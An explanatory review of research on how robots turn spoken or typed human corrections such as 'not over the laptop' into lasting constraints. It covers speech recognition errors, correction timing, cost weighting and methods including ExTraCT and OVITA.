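# Learning robot constraints from spoken human corrections and feedback

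## What does it mean for a robot to learn a constraint from a correction?

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to someone across a table, and the shortest path runs over an open laptop. The person says "not over the laptop". Most people who say this want the arm to go around the laptop now and to keep drinks away from it in the future, even when nobody is watching. Research on learning constraints from corrections studies how a robot can learn a lasting constraint from such a remark.

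A correction is a remark a person makes during or just after a robot's action, telling it to act differently. A constraint is a condition on behaviour that should hold whatever the task, such as keeping drinks away from electronics. A correction concerns one moment, so to learn a constraint that covers future moments, the robot always has to infer something the person didn't say.

To act on the remark, the robot needs a feature that depends on the laptop. A feature is a measurable property of the situation that the robot's software takes into account, such as the distance between cup and laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee et al., 2026) starts from much the same coffee scene and scores a motion by a weighted sum of its features. The weights, called reward weights, set how much each feature counts for or against a motion. If the distance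 to the laptop has a weight of zero, the robot can measure that distance perfectly and still carry the cup straight over the keyboard.

Many planners (the software that chooses the motion) use the same kind of sum with the sign reversed, as a cost that the planner tries to keep low. Other costs can outweigh a constraint in this form. Suppose a planner adds one point for each centimetre of travel and twenty points for passing over the laptop. It will then take a detour that adds ten centimetres. If a stack of books lengthens the detour to thirty centimetres, a planner that is working correctly will go over the laptop again, because that path has the lower cost.

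A hard limit is a constraint that the controller, the software that drives the motors, may not trade off against anything else. It defines a keep-out region, the set of robot states or places that the limit forbids. One way to enforce the limit is with a safety filter, a layer that replaces any planned action that would lead into the region and lets all others through. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built such a filter for a robot that drives around a home, so that a person could put an expensive rug off limits even though the robot's map showed it as free floor. A robot told "not over the laptop" cannot tell from those words alone whether the speaker means a cost or a hard limit, and the speaker may never have thought about it.

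### Instructions, steering and lasting corrections

An instruction such as "bring me the coffee" tells the robot what to do. A steering remark such as "a bit left" adjusts the motion under way and no longer applies once the arm has moved. A lasting correction should keep affecting the robot's behaviour afterwards. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner. "Clean only the living room" changes its goal, "Don't go into the bathrooms!" adds a prohibition, and a hint to try the right end of the wall helps it get unstuck.

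The wording is a poor guide to which of these the robot has received. Suppose a robot holding a lamp for someone doing repairs asks where to point it, and the person answers "not over the laptop" because of the glare. That is an instruction, and it ends with the job. If the robot is holding an empty tray while the person reaches for the keyboard, the same words mean "get out of my way", and the tray may pass over the laptop a minute later. If the robot is holding a full cup, they probably express a rule. Similarly, "a bit left" sounds like pure steering, but it is a standing preference when a left-handed person says it every morning as the robot lowers the cup.

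Sharma and colleagues use a trained network to sort these remarks into constraints and goals. For each remark, the network produces a map of costs and a mask over the map. If the mask leaves the whole map in place, the software treats the remark as a constraint and adds it to a list that stays in force. Otherwise it treats the remark as a goal, and an intermediate goal lapses once the arm comes close enough to it. Sharma and colleagues call the listed constraints permanent, but their algorithm starts with an empty list and runs until the task ends, so it does not carry constraints into the next task.

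### The steps from remark to rule

To turn a correction like "not over the laptop" into a rule, a robot has to hear it, ground the words in the scene, infer what the speaker cares about, and decide which other situations the correction applies to. It then has to store the rule, enforce it, and eventually revise it. Real systems merge some of these steps and skip others.

To process a spoken correction, a robot first turns the sound into text. Speech recognisers sometimes produce words that nobody spoke. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) found this especially in recordings of single words, which is a problem because people give robots short commands. Words can also go missing. *Speech-to-Trajectory* (2025) describes a command to move forward five metres that arrives without its unit. If "not" is lost from "not over the laptop", the robot receives the opposite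 instruction. Some research avoids these errors by having people type. In the coffee demonstration that Chu (2026) reports in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, a person types "Don't spill on the laptop!" to a simulated arm.

Grounding links the words to the objects, places and quantities that the robot perceives. Robots often do this with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text or image locations. The system of Santos and colleagues uses a VLM to draw a box around whatever matches the person's words in the camera image, then uses depth readings to convert the box into an area of floor to avoid. Vague wording makes the boxes less accurate. When the command referred to an "exercise station" instead of naming the floor mat and the weights, the forbidden area covered most of the room.

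Even when the robot knows exactly what a remark refers to, it still has to infer the speaker's reason. The laptop may matter because liquid ruins electronics, or because the person is reading the screen. An empty tray passing overhead would bother someone who is reading but not someone who is only protecting the electronics. The robot cannot infer the reason correctly if it has no feature that corresponds to it. Lee and colleagues distinguish features that are missing, features that are irrelevant, and features at the wrong level of abstraction, as when a robot tracks its distance to one laptop although the person meant all electronics.

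The robot must separately decide which later situations the correction should apply to, which *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the correction's reach. A robot that sets the reach too narrowly carries the next cup over the phone beside the laptop, while one that sets it too broadly refuses to bring coffee to a desk at all. A remark as brief as "Not there" doesn't even specify which object the person means.

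To apply a correction in later tasks, the robot must also save it in a correction memory, a store of past corrections or rules drawn from them that it consults during those tasks. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its planner to write lasting preferences into a profile of the user and to leave temporary requests in the current conversation. If the planner misclassifies a correction, the robot will either keep applying a temporary request in later tasks or lose a lasting preference when the conversation ends.

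Enforcement is the step where the stored rule has to change the robot's motion. A correctly worded rule can still have no effect, because the penalty for breaking it may be too small or the model that moves the arm may not respond to sentences of that kind.

Revision means changing or deleting a stored rule after new feedback. It may be needed because the person has moved the laptop to another room for good, or no longer minds. When a user retracts a preference, CarryOn replaces or removes the entry in the profile. But people do not always announce that their wishes have changed, and then an outdated rule keeps blocking acceptable motions. Zhang and colleagues list reliable revision after such unannounced changes as a problem that their own system, CRAFT, does not solve. CRAFT also keeps a site's declared rules in a separate store, and nothing the robot learns from feedback can relax them.

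The person at the table cannot tell most of these failures apart. If the cup passes over the laptop again, the microphone, the VLM, the memory or the controller could be at fault. The robot can similarly mistake the cause of its own failures. Dropping a cup, for example, is not evidence about where cups belong. Zhang and colleagues therefore record whether a motion succeeded separately from whether the chosen action was acceptable, so that the robot does not learn a false rule from a fumbled grasp.

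### Planning with a cost, and acting without one

The way a correction enters the robot depends on how the robot chooses its movements. One long-established method is to minimise a cost. The planner tries out many candidate motions in calculation and adds up, for each, a price at every time step. In the formulation of Sharma and colleagues, the price has a task part, for instance the remaining distance to the goal, and a base part that keeps the arm away from collisions and from the limits of its joints. The planner selects the cheapest motion, the arm takes the next step of it, and the calculation starts again from the new position. A correction fits into this scheme as one more term:

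total cost = task cost + base cost + correction cost

For "not over the laptop", the correction cost is high above the laptop and low elsewhere. The planner needs no retraining, because it already searches for the lowest-cost path. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take instructions in language, gives a similar example of an arm that has to pick up an apple while staying away from a vase. Every path near the vase gets a high cost, so the planner finds a way round. The hard part is translating the words into the right cost term.

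A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. It typically learns by behavioural cloning, in which training adjusts the model until its actions match those of human demonstrators in the same situations. At run time, as Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) describe in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, the model produces a short chunk of actions, and the robot executes part of it, observes the result and queries the model for another chunk. The robot never compares scores for alternative motions in this loop, so an engineer has no scoring formula to which to add a term for the laptop.

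Adding "but not over the laptop" to the instruction may have no effect, because a vision-language-action model (VLA) may ignore safety wording that its training examples did not contain (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026). Their paper, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, describes a filter outside the model that takes the constraint in words and intervenes when the VLA proposes an action likely to violate it. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output. In that system, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" adds a downward shift to the arm's motion during that one-second interval. The other option is to retrain the model, which requires new data.

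### From pushes to lasting corrections

Work on corrections of this kind began with hands on the arm. Robots that shared a workspace with people had traditionally treated a push as a disturbance: the arm gave way and, once the person let go, returned to its original path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people who push a robot usually do so because it is doing something wrong, and that the push therefore carries information about what they want. Their example is a coffee mug that the robot carries too high above the table, where a fall would break it. The person pushes the arm down. From the push, the robot estimates the path that the person has in mind, compares the features of that path with those of its own plan, and shifts its reward weights by a fraction of the difference:

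new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

If the person's path runs closer to the table, the weights shift to favour staying low, and the arm keeps the mug low for the rest of the task. One task in the user study was avoiding a laptop. The method requires an engineer to list the relevant features beforehand. It was also designed to get only the current task right, so it didn't address how the robot should handle the mug in later tasks.

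Speech added the ability to name things, which a push lacks. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) lets a person talk to a robot arm while guiding it with a joystick. The words determine what the joystick does. After "tilt down a little bit", for example, moving the stick changes the tilt of the gripper. Each new correction goes onto a stack, and the person presses a button to remove it once the arm has done what was needed. Because the corrections are temporary, the method suits steering well but leaves the robot with no lasting constraint.

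Corrections came to last longer bit by bit, though not in strict chronological order. The constraints in Sharma and colleagues' system, which came a year before the joystick system, already lasted until the end of a task. In Santos and colleagues' system, each remark adds an area to the keep-out region and the update rule cannot remove one, so the region can only grow while the robot is running. DROC, another system from 2024, used a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to turn corrections into reusable knowledge. Zhang and colleagues consider it closely related to CRAFT.

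By 2026, researchers were studying how to maintain lasting corrections as a topic in its own right. CarryOn, for example, uses retractable profiles, and CRAFT addresses how widely a correction applies. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are behind on this. Kwon and colleagues can reuse one sentence on every later attempt at the same task, but the model learns nothing from it, and a new task needs a new sentence. They say the open problem is whether such a model can retain what a correction expresses and apply it beyond the original situation.

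## How reliably do people correct robots, and what does speech add?

A robot that learns from a spoken correction such as "not over the laptop" uses it as evidence of what the person wants, but this evidence can be wrong. People sometimes object to a motion that would have turned out fine, or keep quiet while the robot makes a mistake. They may also object too late, or the speech recogniser may get their words wrong.

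Most learning methods assume such errors are rare. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify three assumptions behind this: people correct a robot only when it clearly departs from the goal of the task, they judge accurately whether it needs correcting, and they trade off precision against physical effort. The first two matter as much for speech as for pushes. If both are true, a robot can treat every correction as a sign of bad behaviour and every silence as approval.

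### Missed and unnecessary corrections

To test the assumptions, Wang and colleagues had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Participants corrected the arm by moving it by hand, so the study contains no spoken corrections. Each person watched 64 placements. Half of the participants had a competent robot, whose planned motion would have succeeded in 75% of placements, and the other half had one that would have succeeded in 25%. The motions also differed in legibility, which is how early an observer can tell where the arm is going. Some took the short, efficient path, some exaggerated the direction of the target, and some set off towards the wrong place first. This gave six conditions with ten people in each. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success, but it followed fixed paths.

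People supervising the incompetent robot failed to correct 11.3% of its planned failures, compared with 2.8% for the competent robot. But they unnecessarily corrected only 2.0% of the incompetent robot's planned successes, compared with 9.8% for the competent robot. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They now suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no detectable effect on either kind of error. Individuals differed a lot. For unnecessary corrections of the competent robot, the standard deviation was 17 percentage points, compared with a mean of 9.8%.

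These figures are not quite consistent with the share of uncorrected trials that Wang and colleagues say were planned failures, which is 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. The incompetent robot planned to fail in 48 of its 64 placements. If people missed 11.3% of those, about five failures went uncorrected, alongside about 16 uncorrected successes, so failures would make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected trials. The same calculation for the competent robot gives 1%. If the two competency labels are swapped, the results become about 4% and 9%, which is close to what the paper reports. The labels may therefore have been swapped by mistake. That would reverse the finding, and people would be more likely to overlook the mistakes of a competent robot, as the researchers first expected. We cannot tell from the published averages. Either way, people misjudged between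 4% and 9% of the placements, even though they were watching closely and the colours showed them the right answer.

People probably decide whether to step in in much the same way whether they then push the robot or speak to it, so spoken corrections should have both kinds of error too. The rates could easily differ, because speaking takes less effort than pulling on an arm and because people at home are usually doing something else while the robot works. The lower effort may lead people to miss fewer corrections and make more unnecessary ones.

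Speech may also change how harmful an error is. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more harmful than unnecessary ones, because a person who corrects the arm needlessly still guides it to the right hole. That reasoning doesn't apply to spoken prohibitions, because a needless "not over the laptop" can leave the robot with a rule that nobody wanted.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

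The moment at which someone steps in is itself informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied it with 3,585 physical corrections from the same shape-placing task. (They give the number of participants as 120 and cite the 2025 study for the data, though that study reports 60.) They first trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, given the robot's path and the correct goal. They then used the model in reverse. For each possible goal, they calculated how likely a correction was at the moment when it actually came, and combined this with where the person gripped the arm and which way they first pulled:

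probability of a goal ∝ (probability of the timing, given that goal)^0.8 × (probability of the grip and pull, given that goal)^0.2

The combined estimate was more accurate than timing or grip alone for corrections in the first 90% of the path. When the analysis also included later corrections, grip and pull alone were more accurate than the combined estimate. Timing also added nothing once the correction was complete, because people let go of the arm very close to the right hole.

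Timing may matter more in a spoken correction than in a physical one, because there is no grip or pull to interpret. If someone says "not there" just as the cup reaches the edge of the laptop, the timing is the main clue to what they mean. Nobody in these experiments spoke, so this is a guess.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, later drew more information from the robot's behaviour before the intervention. They assumed that a person's opinion of the motion falls steadily until they step in, so each moment is slightly better than the next, and that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced. They trained two scoring functions on these comparisons. The comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when a correction would come, with an average error of about a second, while those from afterwards were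 particularly good for identifying the goal. Both results held for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

This was an analysis of 876 recorded physical corrections, and the scores have not yet been used to control a robot. The forecasts also covered only trials in which a person corrected the robot, and the model had access to the correct goal, whereas a robot in a kitchen does not know in advance whether a correction will come or what the correct goal is.

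The 876 corrections include only those made in the first 90% of the planned motion, so roughly three quarters of all corrections came in the last 10%. Waiting that long makes sense when only the final position matters, but when a robot is carrying coffee, the harm can happen halfway through the motion.

Reaction time causes a further delay. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, put the average gap between a robot's mistake and the person stopping it at one to two seconds. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 20 to 40 centimetres in that time. It may already have passed the place the person objects to, so a robot that links the remark to its current position will learn the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the correction to the stretch of motion just before the stop. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your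 Robot*, similarly save the two seconds before each intervention. In their system, the person says "stop" first and explains afterwards, so the stop doesn't have to wait for the explanation.

### How well robots recognise speech

The few error rates measured on actual robots come from small tests. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that correctly received 97.9% of spoken commands in a test with three people and 30 commands. Errors occurred only in longer instructions with several steps. The software waits for the word "execute" before it passes a command to the planner. This keeps half-finished sentences from reaching the planner but slows every correction, so the system has a separate emergency word, "STOP".

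*Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which one person spoke to a robot from about a metre away. The speech recogniser got 6.7% of characters wrong, both when the robot stood still and when it turned back and forth. Loud background noise from loudspeakers raised the error rate only to 7.2%. These results are encouraging, but a laboratory test with one person talking is weak evidence of how well the recogniser would work in a family kitchen.

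Error rates are much higher for some speakers. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues tested four recognisers on public recordings, without a robot. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser invents words. Parakeet, the best model on average, had these error rates:

| Type of speech | Word error rate |
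|---|---|
| Accented | 6% |
| Spontaneous | 20% |
| Noisy | 20% |
| Children and older people | 48% |
| Impaired | 86% |

The last two figures are higher because they include recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, many of whom say single words or syllables. This may be why short commands were the hardest here but the easiest in the robot arm's test. That test had different speakers, so brevity alone is probably not the problem.

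According to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), speech recognisers still do worse with older people in noisy homes, especially when their speech is hesitant or monotonous. Television sound and overlapping conversations make recognition even less reliable.

The robot adds its own noise. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) notes that speech recognition is still difficult while a robot is moving, which is when people tend to correct it. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) points out that the microphones on the small humanoid robot NAO sit near the cooling fans.

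None of these figures measures how often a recognition error changes the meaning of a correction. Word error rate counts a missed "not" the same as a missed "the". For learning constraints, a more useful test would count how often the robot learns the wrong prohibition.

Converting speech to text also discards information. *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot system, passes recognised speech to its planner through the same interface as typed instructions, so the planner gets the words but not the voice. *VLAS* (2025) instead feeds speech directly into a vision-language-action model (VLA), partly because a transcript does not show who is speaking. In a shared office, the laptop meant by "not over my laptop" depends on who says it.

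### Broken-off sentences and pointing words

People often correct themselves in mid-sentence. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "get me the red, uhm, no the blue box". The "no" corrects the speaker's own words, not the robot's behaviour, so a robot that takes every "no" as an objection would learn a false lesson. Earlier work by the same group found that such self-corrections are extremely common when people carry out a task together.

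The word "actually" can be just as important. If someone asks for a box from the white table and then says "actually, pick up a box from the blue table", the second request replaces the first. Without "actually", the robot should fetch both boxes. Thierauf and colleagues built a system that detects such signals in spoken instructions and works out whether the robot must first undo an earlier action. They demonstrated it on two robots.

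Other remarks cannot be understood from a transcript alone. "Not there" may depend on a pointing finger or a glance, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is poorly equipped for pointing and other gestures. Words that seem precise can also be ambiguous. In the joystick study by Cui and colleagues, some people said "rotate" or "tilt" from their own point of view and others from the robot's. "No, the other way" failed because the system interpreted each remark without reference to the one before. A push avoids these problems because it happens at a particular place and in a particular direction.

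### "Verbal" corrections typed on a keyboard

Much of the evidence on verbal corrections doesn't involve speech. Liu and colleagues describe teaching a robot by talking to it, but in their experiments one computer science student typed all the corrections. Sharma and colleagues work with text strings and trained their model on sentences built from templates. The user study by Lee and colleagues also used typed corrections. Thierauf and colleagues did use spoken language, as did Shi and colleagues, who placed a microphone near the robot. Shi and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its tasks, so their success rates include the effect of any speech recognition errors but don't show how large that effect was.

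A typed correction reaches the robot as a complete sentence, with no misheard words and usually no hesitations such as "uhm, no". In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the robot had already stopped, so the student had time to choose the words. Success rates from studies that use typed corrections probably overstate how well the same methods would work with speech, but none of these papers directly compares typed and spoken corrections.

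Detailed corrections can help a robot much more than short ones, but someone who has to react quickly, for example to coffee tilting over a keyboard, is more likely to give a short one. Liu and colleagues compared detailed corrections, such as telling the robot to move left to grasp the cup, with short ones that only told it to move closer to the cup. As a baseline, they let the language model choose better actions without human feedback. In four simulated tasks, the short corrections raised the success rate by at most five percentage points over this baseline, and in one task they did not raise it. The detailed ones added between 3 and 15 points.

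## How does a correction become a cost that the planner weighs?

One way to turn a remark into a cost is a formula written by hand. Park, Jia and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Generation of Motion Plans from Attribute-Based Natural Language Instructions Using Dynamic Constraint Mapping*, give one for the command "Don't put the cup on the laptop". The planner adds up its value over the whole motion:

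repulsion cost = total over time of exp(−c × distance from gripper to laptop)

The constant c sets how quickly the cost fades with distance. If c is 10 per metre, each second the arm spends at the laptop adds 1 to the cost, each second at 10 centimetres adds 0.37, and each second at 30 centimetres adds 0.05. The cost therefore rises steeply near the laptop but has little effect on how the arm moves over the rest of the table.

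The formula is crude because it treats the laptop as a single point and measures distance from the gripper regardless of what the gripper is holding, so an empty gripper gets the same cost as one holding a full cup. The planner can also reduce the cost by crossing faster, although a separate cost on fast joint movement discourages this. A second at the laptop adds at most 1 to the repulsion cost, so the remark's effect depends on the weight by which the planner multiplies that cost before adding it to the costs for collisions, smoothness and distance from the target. Park and colleagues point out, using gripper speed as their example, that the planner will compromise on a cost with a low weight.

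A trained model supplies the weight. It breaks the sentence into phrases, links each phrase to an object, place or action, and predicts up to 22 numbers for the planner: five weights, 16 values for positions and orientations, and the constant c. For the training set of up to 100,000 examples, the researchers assigned the correct numbers by hand or synthesised them from other examples. How strongly the robot reacts to "don't" therefore depends on numbers chosen by the researchers, not the speaker.

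When a person says "Don't put it there", the model places the source of the repulsion just below the gripper's current position. The person doesn't have to point, but the method doesn't account for their reaction time. In one trial, a real robot was carrying a soda can towards a book too thin for its sensor to detect as an obstacle. The person said "stop" and then "don't put it there", and the robot avoided the book. In simulation, the same words kept a cube off a laptop after about a tenth of a second of computing. Park and colleagues report success rates only for a different task, picking up one of two red objects. The robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials after training on 1,000 examples, and in all 10 after training on 10,000.

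### A network that draws the costs

Sharma and colleagues replaced the hand-written formula with their network that sorts remarks into constraints and goals. It takes an image from above, the robot's state and the person's sentence, and the software multiplies the resulting cost map by the mask, which consists of ones and zeros:

correction cost = cost map × mask

The network learned to distinguish constraints from goals from its training examples. For "stay away" sentences, the cost was highest at the centre of the object and fell evenly with distance, and the mask was one everywhere. For goals such as "go to the left of the bottle", the examples came from successful paths. The cost of each point on the path was the distance still to travel, and the mask was one on the path and zero off it.

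While the robot works, the software repeats this loop:

1. It reads the robot's state and checks for a new remark.
2. If there is one, the network produces a cost map and a mask.
3. A map with a mask of all ones joins the list of constraints.
4. Any other map becomes a temporary goal, which the software drops once the cost at the robot's position falls below a threshold.
5. The planner chooses the arm's next step using the updated total cost.

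In that total, the correction cost is split into two terms:

total cost = task cost + base cost + temporary goal + all listed constraints

According to the paper's text, the software switches the task cost off while a temporary goal is active, but the printed algorithm leaves it in the sum. Neither version multiplies the constraints by a weight, so their strength depends on the scale the researchers used for the training maps, which was 0 to 255.

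The network runs only when the person speaks, so the list contains finished maps rather than a rule about laptops. If someone then moves the laptop 20 centimetres, the stored map still penalises its old position, at least in the algorithm as printed.

The template sentences used for training referred to 100 simulated scenes, each with two of four grocery items (a box of crackers, a bleach bottle, a can of Spam and a bottle of mustard). Without corrections, the planner failed to reach its goal in 6.4% of cases. One correction fixed 81% of these failures, and a second brought the total to 93%. Overall success rose from 94% without corrections to 98% with one and 99% with two.

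These results are good, but they address a different problem from the coffee and the laptop. The planner got stuck in dead ends behind objects because it looked only 30 steps ahead and kept reducing its distance to the goal. The corrections specified which way to go around. The experiments didn't test whether the arm kept away from something the person cared about. Sharma and colleagues report 95% success for "stay away" instructions, but they define success as ending within 20 pixels of a goal and don't explain how that applies to avoidance.

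The network was less reliable when the sentence was the only information about the goal. It succeeded in 69% of the cases that the planner could solve with the goal's coordinates. Simple directions and changes of speed always worked, while "left of" worked in 45% of cases and "behind" in 20%. Without the mask, overall success fell to 58%. On a real arm, the network handled 17 of 20 new phrasings but only 4 of 10 objects that were not in its training data. It worked with cups and a plate but not with a book or a pen.

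Most failures came from gaps in the mask or from a few wrong pixels along the path. Some masks ran off the edge of the image. When the scene contained two objects of the same kind, the network drew a path to each, so a table with two laptops could cause an error. These errors matter more on the real arm because the planner checked for collisions only with the table and relied on the correction cost to keep the arm from hitting anything else.

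One demonstration resembles the coffee scene. The arm passes dangerously close to some glass containers until a person tells it to "go through the bottom of spam", after which it keeps a safe distance. But under the system's rules, this instruction is a temporary goal, so the system adds no constraint about glass to its list. The arm avoids the glass on this trip because the new route happens to go around it.

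### Bending the path

Yow, Garg and colleagues (2024) argue in *ExTraCT* that when a single network maps language to motion, nobody can tell whether a failure came from the words or from the movement. Their system handles the two separately. It generates short descriptions of possible changes to the path for every object in the scene, such as "Stay away from {object}" or "Move closer to {object}", and for six directions, including up, down, left and right. A small language model converts the person's sentence and each description into a list of numbers, and the software picks the description whose numbers are most similar to the sentence's. If the best match scores below 0.6, the system can alert the user instead of guessing.

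Each description belongs to a feature that changes the path in a fixed way. For "stay away from the laptop", the software pushes outwards every point of the planned path within a set radius of the laptop. A final step adjusts the result to what the arm's joints can do. The correction never becomes a cost, so the planner doesn't weigh it against anything, but the correction also doesn't carry over to the next path.

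Yow and colleagues compared ExTraCT with LaTTe, a network that turns a sentence and a path directly into a new path. On about 65,000 examples from LaTTe's own dataset, ExTraCT changed the path in the right direction 89% of the time and LaTTe 73%. For corrections about the distance to an object, the figures were 86% and 53%, so LaTTe did little better than chance. In a study with 15 people, ExTraCT was right for 88% of corrections and LaTTe for 56%.

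The test for these distance corrections was lenient. ExTraCT passed if the path's closest point to the object was any farther away than before. A cup whose path shifted two centimetres towards the edge of the laptop but still passed over the keyboard would count as a success.

The remaining errors show that matching by similarity can confuse sentences with opposite meanings, because they often share most of their words and the language model scores them as similar. "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" scored 0.91 against its opposite, "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat", but 0.90 against "Walk a lot further away from the Egyptian cat". In the user study, the system matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple" and would have moved the arm towards it. The 0.6 threshold offers little protection because such wrong matches score so high. Adding the misunderstood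 phrases to the list of descriptions fixed the errors that had occurred. ExTraCT also handles only one feature per correction, so it fails on "Move away from bottle and then closer to cup".

### Language models that write the change themselves

More recent systems mostly leave the translation to large general-purpose models, which need no training on robot corrections. In *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short program that moves the points of the path. The user gets an explanation of the program from a second model and can then ask for changes. Across 230 paths, people judged 81.4% of the results correct or nearly correct, and they rated OVITA above both LaTTe and ExTraCT. OVITA can follow instructions that fit no template, such as raising every point of the path except the last.

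OVITA is slow, however, taking 12.3 seconds per correction with language models from 2024, compared with 0.4 seconds for ExTraCT. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers about two and a half metres in 12.3 seconds, so OVITA is better suited to changing a path before the robot sets off than to redirecting an arm that is already carrying a cup towards the laptop. Vague words such as "very" can also cause errors, because the model has to choose a number for them.

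Other systems keep the planner and have the model write its costs. *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLM a library of 12 cost terms, such as the distance between two points or whether the gripper is holding an object. The VLM divides the task into stages, selects terms and weights for each, and revises them after watching failures in simulation. With up to two revisions, the system solved 36 of 40 simulated trials, compared with 11 of 40 for Language to Rewards, a 2023 system that also assembles costs from ready-made terms. Programs that had worked in simulation succeeded in 32 of 40 runs on a real arm.

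Lu and colleagues tested instructions and automatic feedback, not human corrections, but one of their trials shows how a leftover cost can block a task. The robot had to put an eraser on a box and let go, but the VLM's costs for the final stage still included one for not holding the eraser, so the robot never released it. The VLM found the mistake and removed the term. A permanent constraint can cause the same problem in a later stage of a task, but the robot cannot simply delete it, because a person asked for it.

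The library also limits what a correction can express. It has a term for keeping a point inside a box-shaped region but none for keeping it outside. "Not over the laptop" would have to be encoded as something like a minimum gap to one side of the laptop, which rules out good paths on the other side.

*OopsieRecover* (2026) is closer to the original problem because it starts from human interventions. If a mug hits a coffee machine on its way to a tray, the system stores the correction as a cost with three parts. A gate, either 0 or 1, determines when the correction is relevant, a correction term keeps the mug clear of the machine, and a task term moves it towards the tray. All three refer to objects by name and to the geometry between them, so the cost moves with the machine when someone moves it. The finished maps in Sharma and colleagues' list cannot do this.

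Not every recent system uses a cost. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), the person comments at the end of a subtask, and the VLM changes the parameters that shape the arm's next attempt.

### How a stored correction gets outweighed

As with the stack of books earlier, a longer detour can outweigh a correction, and the weight needed to prevent this depends on the scene. Suppose the straight path from the coffee machine to the person is 1.0 metre long, and 0.4 metres of it lie above the laptop. A detour around the laptop is 1.3 metres long. The planner uses this cost:

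cost = length of path + w × metres above the laptop

The straight path costs 1.0 + 0.4w and the detour costs 1.3, so the robot takes the detour only if w is greater than 0.75. If someone then puts a box on the table and the detour grows to 1.6 metres, w must be greater than 1.5 to keep the cup away from the laptop.

| Weight w | Box on the table? | Cost of straight path | Cost of detour | The robot takes |
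|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 1.2 | 1.3 | the straight path |
| 1 | No | 1.4 | 1.3 | the detour |
| 1 | Yes | 1.4 | 1.6 | the straight path |
| 2 | Yes | 1.8 | 1.6 | the detour |

At w = 1, the robot follows the correction only until the box arrives. The correction is still in memory with the same weight, but to the person, the robot seems to have forgotten it.

A second remark can have the same effect as the box. If "hurry up" doubles the cost of each metre travelled, then at w = 1 and without the box, the straight path costs 2.4 and the detour costs 2.6. The robot therefore crosses the laptop, although nobody withdrew or contradicted the first correction.

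Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied software that learns from an expert's behaviour. When the expert avoids a place, the software can explain this by inferring either a penalty or a prohibition. In their simplest example, a dangerous path earns a reward of 2 and a safe one earns 1, and the expert takes the safe path. A penalty slightly larger than 1 explains that choice. If a new environment slightly raises the dangerous path's reward relative to the safe path's, the same penalty is no longer enough.

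Experiments in four small grid worlds confirmed this. The reward for reaching the goal was raised from 1 to between 2 and 15, and movement was made less predictable. In these new worlds, the software that had learned penalties entered forbidden squares, while the software that had learned prohibitions learned to stay out. However, the software needed fewer examples to learn penalties than prohibitions. The experiments did not include spoken corrections, but a robot that stores "not over the laptop" as a penalty faces the same problem whenever it moves to a different table.

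A planner is sometimes right to let other costs outweigh a constraint. *IMPACT* (2025) uses a VLM to judge which objects a robot arm may touch. In one scene, the planner pushes a stack of books aside at a cost of 23.5 because the detour would cost 50. Most people would probably agree with that choice. The same planner gives a push towards a stack of bowls an infinite cost, so no saving can justify it. A spoken correction such as "not over the laptop" does not specify how large the weight w should be.

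The software has to choose a weight. In *CoRAL* (2026), a language model writes the planner's cost function as code, with instructions to make every weight a number and "choose reasonable magnitudes". In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model turns a passenger's request into whole-number weights from 0 to 10, and must explain the change in simple terms without mentioning weights or costs. That makes the explanation easier to read, but a passenger could easily mistake a preference with a weight of 7 for a guarantee.

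No penalty weight is correct in general. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a weight means nothing on its own, because it only sets how much one quantity counts against the others. It rarely carries over from one problem to the next. Their paper is about training neural networks, where testing each weight can take a full training run, but the arithmetic is the same for a robot arm.

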